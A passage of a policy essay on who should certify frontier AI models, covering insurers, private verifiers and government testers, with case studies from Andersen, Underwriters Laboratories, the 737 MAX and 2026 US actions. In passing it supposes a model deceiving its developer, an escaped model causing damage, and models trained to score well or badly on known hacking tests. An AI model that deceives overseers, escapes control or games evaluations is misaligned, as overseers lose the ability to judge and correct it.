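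In August 2005 the Justice Department announced that KPMG, another big firm, had admitted helping wealthy clients evade about $2.5 billion in tax through fraudulent shelters. KPMG agreed to pay $456 million and accept an outside monitor. In return, prosecutors postponed the criminal case, then dropped it after the firm kept to the agreement. The attorney general, Alberto Gonzales, said that convicting an organisation can hurt innocent workers and even the national economy.

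The cases differed in more than size. KPMG admitted wrongdoing, while Andersen had refused to admit guilt as a firm. But Brickey reports that Andersen had asked for an agreement to postpone prosecution. By 2005 prosecutors had seen what an indictment could do to an accounting firm, and a second collapse would have left only three large firms. Each of the four that remained after Andersen could reasonably expect more lenient treatment than Andersen had received, because the market would find it harder to do without that firm.

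Frontier AI could reach this position sooner, since closing one of three certifiers could remove a third of the capacity to test for the worst dangers. California would then find it hard to use its power to end a verifier's designation.

A regulator therefore needs penalties that don't close the certifier. It could fine the firm, bar it from taking new clients or make it pay a rival to repeat its recent work. It could also suspend the people responsible, but Andersen's promotion of a suspended partner shows how little a suspension achieves if the firm doesn't take it seriously. The regulator should also plan for a closure, for example by requiring each certifier to keep records that another team could take over.

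### Insurers as certifiers

An insurer has already promised to pay claims, so a misjudgement can cost it money even without a lawsuit or damage to its reputation. It also has a reason not to be too strict, because, as Weil points out, it loses money on claims if it charges too little and loses the client if it charges too much. When it has mild doubts about a system, it can raise the premium, whereas a certifier may have to choose between a pass and a fail.

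In 1894, fire insurers backed the founding of the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, which became Underwriters Laboratories, the American testing company whose mark appears on billions of products. Electricity was new and dangerous, and the insurers had to pay when insured buildings burned down, so they wanted honest tests. Manufacturers now pay for the tests, as developers would under most plans for AI certification. Weil thinks this works for household goods because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it might hurt. An AI agent could attack a company that had never bought it, so its buyers have less reason to insist on safety.

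Car insurance covers people outside the contract more effectively. Nearly every US state makes car owners insure against harm to others, so insurers pay when a driver hits a pedestrian. Insurers also fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians. The compulsory insurance that Weil proposes for AI developers would work similarly. The insurer would assess the developer, or hire specialists to do so, and would reassess it after a major change, such as a new frontier training run. It could also refuse to continue the policy until the developer fixed a problem.

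Compulsory insurance would give insurers the power to close a developer. Weil accepts this, arguing that a premium too high for a company to afford steers it away from harmful practices. That is reasonable if several insurers compete and price the risk well. If only one insurer were willing to cover frontier AI, a mistaken refusal would be as serious for the developer as losing a licence.

Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, underwriters at Lloyd's of London back policies against chatbot errors, and some cyber policies cover security failures that AI causes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) urges insurers to reward clients that adopt any robust standard for AI agents, a category in which AIUC-1 competes. It also suggests that governments recognise private standards in their guidance or purchasing. Government recognition could spread good standards, but it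 would also give insurers' standards some of the official backing that made credit ratings valuable even when they were wrong.

Experience with cyberattacks gives some support to the idea. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in, standard during the 2010s. But an insurer can easily check whether a company uses that precaution, while it is much harder to check whether a developer would notice that its model was deceiving it.

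### What insurers don't pay for

A liability insurer pays an outsider only if the law makes its client pay. Insurance therefore probably won't work without liability, according to comments on the Institute for Law & AI's page *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025). California has so far been cautious about adding liability. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) explain in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which focused on developers' liability, and a year later signed SB 53, which limits financial penalties to $1 million per violation. Victims can still sue under ordinary law, but a developer that expects to owe them little has no reason to buy much cover.

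Policy limits matter most for rare disasters. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, and the developer's policy pays up to $1 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the insurer's expected payment is $1 million. A safeguard that halved the risk would save the public $500 million a year and the insurer $500,000. If the safeguard cost $5 million a year, the insurer would have no financial reason to demand it. The developer might not want it either. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* notes that once a disaster is big enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to care how much bigger the disaster gets.

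Weil suggests spreading such losses across the industry, as American law does for nuclear power. After an accident at one reactor, the owners of all licensed reactors may have to contribute. If ten AI developers each had to contribute up to $10 billion, victims could claim up to $100 billion, and every developer would have a reason to object to a reckless rival. That would cover only a tenth of the damage in the example. Governments could cover part of the rest, but *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) warns that a badly designed state guarantee creates severe moral hazard, in which companies take more risk because somebody else will pay.

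Courts could also act before a disaster happens. Weil proposes that they award extra damages in near misses, based on the catastrophe that the developer's conduct nearly caused. Suppose an escaped model does $2 million of damage before engineers stop it, and experts estimate that it had a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The court could add $1 billion to the award. The developer would pay for the risk it took even though the disaster never came, but the amount would depend almost entirely on the experts' estimate, and an estimate of 0.1% would reduce the extra damages to $100 million.

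Weil argues that under compulsory insurance the government would only have to set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay, which requires no expertise in AI. But for extreme risks that the premium does not reflect, he wants insurers to disclose their risk assessments and be held accountable for false ones, and he wants the government to keep some direct oversight. Officials would therefore still need enough technical skill to judge the most dangerous models.

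## When the state is the certifier

Officials with enough technical skill to supervise insurers and private verifiers could also test the most dangerous models themselves. A government laboratory doesn't have to win clients, and a developer can't replace it with a more lenient one. It can also handle classified information about weapons. But its staff answer to politicians, who may want a company to pass or fail for reasons unrelated to safety.

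### Which tests need a public body

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines who carries out audits in nine fields: civil aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, financial securities, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, government contractors and power grids. It found that public bodies do more of the auditing where a failure could badly hurt outsiders, the risk is uncertain, audits are expensive and the auditor has to see sensitive information. The number of companies also matters, because a public body can more easily keep up with a few companies than with thousands.

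At US nuclear plants, a public body judges the cybersecurity evidence and collects some of it, while the operator collects the rest. Radio devices do less harm when they fail, and there are too many kinds for a public body to test each one, so private parties do most of the testing.

Stein and colleagues derive three steps for choosing an auditor from these cases. A government first asks whether an audit is critical. If so, a public body should carry it out or appoint the auditor. Companies should choose their own auditors only when the risks are familiar and the test is standard. The government then asks who has the staff, skills and access for the job, or could build them efficiently. Private firms are a better fit when there are many audits to do and they need little secret information. Finally, the government picks the kind of auditor that fits both answers.

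By this logic, a private laboratory can count the allergies that Halden's assistant misses. An omission can kill a patient, but the danger is familiar and any competent laboratory can repeat the count. Many companies may also sell similar products. Few companies make frontier models, and a test of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen is hard to standardise and produces results that could be dangerous. Stein and colleagues want public bodies directly involved in such tests, especially where testers need to examine the model's internals as well as its answers. They would leave standard benchmark tests and audits of a company's management and security mostly to private firms under public supervision.

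By one estimate, a large jurisdiction such as the US or the EU might need hundreds of public auditing staff, and testing for a single threat could occupy up to a dozen of them. Many would have to be technical specialists, who make up more than 70% of the audit teams at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The European Commission's evaluation unit is far smaller than the estimated need.

The nine cases show what governments do, which doesn't always work. Stein and colleagues assumed that an arrangement suited to its industry would perform well, rather than measuring how well each one performed. They also treated public bodies as highly independent because the public scrutinises them. Aviation is one of their two clearest examples of strong public involvement, yet US regulators left much of the certification of the 737 MAX to Boeing.

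### Stigler and the demand for licences

The economist George Stigler gave the classic reason to distrust state licensing in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). Industries often seek regulation, he argued, because a government can do things for them that they can't, such as keep out new competitors. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed any new major airline since its creation in 1938. Established companies lobby hard for such barriers because each gains a lot from them, and customers individually lose too little to fight back.

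Suppose a licence for a frontier model costs $50 million in tests and paperwork. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1% of it on the licence, but a newcomer with $100 million would have to spend half. If the licence keeps out a newcomer that would have taken 2% of the large company's sales, it protects $1 billion of those sales a year. The large company can therefore profit from a costly rule, even if the rule does nothing for safety.

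In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked a Senate subcommittee for a new agency that would license AI models above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, backed licensing the same month. IBM's representative at the hearing wanted Congress to regulate risky uses of AI instead.

Critics including Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused leading developers of using fears about AI to shut out competitors. They were especially concerned for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Meta was releasing such models, so it had a stake in the dispute too. Altman wanted to exempt small companies and open-source projects below the capability threshold. That would have protected most start-ups, but not one about to catch up with OpenAI, the kind of rival OpenAI had most reason to fear.

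Later events don't fit Stigler's theory neatly. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that OpenAI openly supported licensing at the time, but the plan OpenAI published in 2026 included no licence. A company that wanted a licence mainly for protection from rivals would probably have kept asking for one.

An established company may also want a law that limits what the state can do to it. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, the draft would apply only when 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, and would effectively make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model. Hashim judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and wrote that it arguably made a dangerous release harder to prevent than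 it is under existing law (*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, 2026). After safety advocates objected, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

By then both the Pentagon and the Commerce Department had acted against Anthropic, so the company had an obvious reason to want a single authority and a definite threshold. Those limits would protect developers from arbitrary officials, but they would also make it harder to stop a model that ought to be stopped.

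### Testing by agreement

The US government already tests frontier models, but only with their developers' consent. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that its testing centre, CAISI, had signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued on renegotiated terms. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, the agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after release and do related research.

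CAISI charges no fees and has no competitor, but Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, doubts that it is independent of the industry. CAISI relies on voluntary agreements, describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government, and gives national security priority over matters such as privacy. Like METR, it needs developers to keep cooperating. Hatheway, a technology policy student at Columbia, would rather give universities and nonprofits the money and computing power to test models themselves. They would still need the developer's permission, or a legal right, to examine an unreleased model.

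On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that encourages developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier version asked for 90 days. According to a note by the lobbying firm BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Trump was due to sign a draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns.

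The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Pentagon, decides which models the order covers. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that the NSA, the Treasury and the government's cybersecurity agency develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and set the threshold for coverage. A model with ordinary hacking skills but unusual knowledge of pathogens might therefore not be covered.

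President Trump's AI cybersecurity order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that the order, although voluntary in form, sets up a substantial system for reviewing models before release. A developer may also find it hard to decline an invitation to take part from a government that buys its products and can restrict its exports.

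### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the detailed framework for these reviews by the 1 August deadline. On 4 August they briefed companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the administration had no plans to publish the framework.

People familiar with the framework described parts of it to reporters. Nolan (2026) writes in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the framework reportedly covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and present national security risks. One person familiar with the briefing said neither term had a clear definition. Several officials would run each review, with no single agency in charge. Developers would submit a model when it was almost ready for launch. During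 the review, they would keep it in a high-security environment and limit their own employees' access to it. These restrictions could also limit the harm a model does inside the company before release.

Smaller and open-source developers feared that Washington was shaping the rules in conversations with a few dominant firms. Forlini's sources said that some smaller companies attended the meeting, but Nolan's source said that only a handful of companies were present for the discussion of the framework. Semafor noted that companies that hadn't been briefed might have to decide whether to take part without knowing the terms.

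Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework. Their makers would avoid the delay and expense of a government review, but customers might prefer a closed model that had been through one. Some makers of open models weren't sure whether they could volunteer for one. The exclusion also covers the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most.

Twenty-eight organisations, from the progressive Center for American Progress to Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for smaller government, asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the other signatories argued that sharing it only with the largest companies could enable regulatory capture and entrench those companies' models. They also pointed out that Congress was writing its own rules for frontier AI without full access to the administration's.

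The administration hasn't publicly explained why the whole framework must stay secret. Forlini reported that it was unclear whether the reason was national security, a wish to avoid input from outside researchers, or something else. The coalition accepted that officials might need to withhold some parts. If officials published the exact hacking tests, for instance, developers could train models to do well or badly on them. That risk doesn't justify hiding which companies may apply, who decides, or how a developer can challenge the decision.

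### Four days at CAISI

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run CAISI, but he was out after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House had him removed when it realised he had worked for Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon. The department was less specific. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reports that Burns was still onboarding, and that an official thanked him but said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

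If the Post's account is right, the White House applied a political test when it objected to Burns's link with a company it was fighting. It would be reasonable to worry about a director who had recently worked for a company that CAISI tests, but a conflict-of-interest rule would normally apply before the appointment, and it would also cover Burns's time at OpenAI.

His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after about three months, and the administration didn't say why, according to NDTV's *US AI Safety Agency Head Chris Fall Resigns After Three Months*. Arvind Raman, who runs the standards institute that houses CAISI, became acting director while keeping his existing job. CAISI may also have been losing influence. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* notes that the White House did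 not name it among the agencies developing Gold Eagle, a new clearinghouse for finding and fixing cyber vulnerabilities.

Nobody has shown that these changes altered a test result. But even without an order, a CAISI scientist who believes that the White House removed Burns over Anthropic might hesitate to report that an Anthropic model is safe, or that a favoured company's model isn't.

### Taking a model off the market

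On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order against licensing, his administration placed strict export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Export controls restrict foreigners' access to a technology, but Anthropic ended up taking the models offline for everyone, so the administration stopped them without needing a licensing system.

The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) attributes the controls to concern about the models' offensive cyber abilities. The White House also said that Anthropic had made Mythos available to a foreign organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. Either could be a good reason to act. But a source familiar with the administration's thinking also complained in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that Anthropic had not tried hard enough to talk to the administration and "appreciate the ideological differences".

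Personal relationships also seem to have helped resolve the conflict. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was worried about what Mythos could do to the financial sector, and that chief of staff Susie Wiles, who was receptive to his concerns, helped reopen contact with Anthropic. The government worked with the company to strengthen security before the models returned, which suggests that there was something to fix. But Anthropic had no published standard for how much security would be enough.

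Anthropic had little legal recourse. Courts can normally overturn a federal agency's decision if it is arbitrary or lacks evidence, but the 2018 law on export controls exempts decisions made under it from such review. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution. A licensing law with published criteria and a right of appeal could therefore have protected Anthropic better than having no licensing law did.

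### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

In a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of Claude, Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use the model for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which lets it exclude the company's products from defence contracts.

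The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A military that relies on a model has good reason to worry if the supplier objects to some of its missions and could change how the model behaves. Anthropic regarded the designation as punishment for speaking out about how the military should use AI.

Courts have ruled once for each side. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court accepted the security argument and upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, which summarised both rulings in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), reported that the September ruling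 still stood in mid-November.

The designation is a procurement decision, which the Pentagon could make without finding that Claude was unsafe for the public. Anthropic could still sell Claude to hospitals and banks. Its rivals did not have to pass a safety test to avoid the designation. Governments, like other customers, may refuse to buy a product when they dislike the terms.

Anthropic's dispute over a military contract shows how broadly officials can interpret a ground for refusal. Every developer that updates its models can influence them, so officials could apply "ability to influence" to nearly any supplier and choose which ones to exclude. Anthropic lost defence work but kept its other customers. If the same officials had also controlled a licence to sell frontier models, the company could have lost its whole business.

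### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

A public certifier can also depend on the company it judges, because the company has more engineers and knows its own product better. In the United States, no airline can fly a new type of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has approved the design. The FAA can't examine every part itself, so for decades it has delegated some of the work to manufacturers' employees. At the time of the 737 MAX crashes, about 1,500 people at Boeing reviewed designs on the FAA's behalf. Boeing paid and managed them, and an FAA office of about 45 people supervised them.

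For the 737 MAX, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the plane's nose down when a single sensor showed it pointing too high. During development, Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful. The FAA staff who decided what pilots had to learn didn't know that when they agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. False sensor readings triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

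Investigators for a House committee concluded in 2020 that the FAA had delegated too much of its work to Boeing and that some Boeing employees had failed to give the agency important information. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents who did the FAA's work reported potential undue pressure. These employees were supposed to represent the FAA, but Boeing decided their pay and promotions.

The FAA made a serious mistake of its own. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. After the second crash, China and the EU grounded the MAX before the FAA did. Passengers there benefited from having a regulator that could disagree with the FAA.

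Delegating certification work to aircraft manufacturers had a good record before the Boeing 737 MAX. US airlines had only one passenger death in an accident between 2010 and 2018. Delegation failed on a new feature of the MAX whose dangers the regulator didn't understand. Rating agencies similarly did better on ordinary corporate bonds than on mortgage securities. A frontier AI model has many more new features with poorly understood dangers than an updated 737.

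Congress responded in December 2020 with a law that requires the FAA to approve each person who does its work at a manufacturer. Manufacturers must disclose more about safety-critical systems, and managers who interfere with these staff can face penalties. The law also limits delegation for new safety-critical features until the FAA has examined them. An expert panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing had made interference harder but that managers could still retaliate.

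The FAA had also taken over the final inspection of each new 737 MAX in 2019. In September 2025 it let Boeing do these inspections again in alternate weeks. This gives the FAA a simple check on Boeing, since defects that turn up only in the FAA's weeks would suggest that Boeing's inspectors are missing them.

A public AI certifier could use the same method. It might let a developer's staff run most of the routine tests but repeat a random sample of them itself. For a new capability, it might run every test itself until it understood the danger. It would need many more specialists than CAISI would need if it only read the developer's summaries.

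### Two bills that would let Washington block a model

Members of Congress put forward two strong proposals in the first week of December 2026. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, wrote the MONITOR Act. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the two. Both proposals would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, but they would divide the work differently.

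| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests the model | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators based inside the company |
| When it needs to pass | Before release | Before release or use inside the company |
| Who can block it | The regulator, by withholding approval | The Commerce Secretary |
| On what evidence | The verifiers' assessments | Government tests against government standards |
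| What appeal the developer has | Ordinary court review, unless the final law changes it | The same; the sponsors promise due process |

Under the MONITOR Act, a private verifier would examine the model and a public official would approve or reject it. The verifier may want the developer's business, and the official may have political motives. If the verifier's report were public, an official who rejected a model with a good report would at least have to do so openly. In September, Schiff (2026) called for "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, but his bill will achieve that only if the rules on choosing and paying verifiers are strict.

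The SAFE AI Act solves the problem of payment by using government evaluators, but the same department would set the standards, run the tests and decide whether to block the model. CAISI could also make a company limit how fast its models' capabilities grow, or how much it puts into developing them, and require a minimum of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Such a power may be necessary if models begin to improve themselves, but an official who wanted to help one developer could use it to slow another.

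Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months, but the secretary's emergency power to halt a model would begin almost immediately. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, describes this power as "targeted" and limited to models that pose a serious and immediate danger. During those 18 months, however, the secretary could stop a model before the evaluators and standards that should inform that decision were in place. Congress could reduce this risk by making each early order expire after 30 days unless a judge extended it.

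The two bills also differ in what happens when officials do nothing. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would have to wait for approval, so an official could block a model by not acting on the application. Under the SAFE AI Act, the secretary would apparently have to issue an order to block a model that the evaluators had tested, and the developer could challenge that order in court.

Neither bill would override stronger state laws. A Senate draft in September would have overridden them and let Washington block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). State laws could act as a second check if a federal certifier became too lenient, but they can't help a developer that Washington has refused unfairly.

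### Limits on a public certifier

Published criteria would have answered many of the complaints about the August framework. The certifier should publish which models need a review, what counts as failing and who decides. It can keep the test questions secret if it publishes the threshold for failing and has outside experts with security clearance check that the questions match that threshold. Small companies with no contacts at the White House could then plan for a review.

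Deadlines stop officials from blocking a model by delaying its review, but a certifier that is short of staff may miss them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a proposal for compulsory tests by CAISI under which a developer could release its model if CAISI didn't finish in time. The requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity. If CAISI could test two models a month and five arrived in the same month, three would be released untested, and developers would learn to submit their models together. If those three had to wait, officials would choose which companies waited. The certifier could test models in order of arrival, with one extension allowed for a stated reason, and Congress could fund reserve testers for busy months.

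Written reasons make a political refusal harder to disguise, especially if the technical staff publish their findings before a minister decides. In 2011 the head of the FDA concluded that an emergency contraceptive was safe to sell without a prescription to buyers of any age, but the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, overruled her. Both put their reasons on record. In 2013 a federal judge ordered the government to lift the age restriction and called the secretary's decision politically motivated.

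That judgment came sixteen months after the refusal, by which time a frontier model could be obsolete. Judicial review of AI decisions would have to be much faster, with judges who can see classified evidence and technical advisers who work for neither side. The court could ask whether the certifier had followed its published criteria and had treated a rival's model with similar results in the same way, without having to decide whether the model was safe. Courts should also be able to hear challenges to approvals, because a developer will never appeal against the approval of its own dangerous model.

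A fixed term would protect a director from removal after four days, but the protection might not last long. The FAA's administrator has a five-year term, yet Michael Whitaker, who took the job in October 2023, left on the day Trump returned to office in January 2025. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that recent Supreme Court decisions have also weakened the independence of federal agencies. Congress could better protect the scientists below the director by making their jobs permanent civil-service posts and giving them the right to publish findings that the director rejects.
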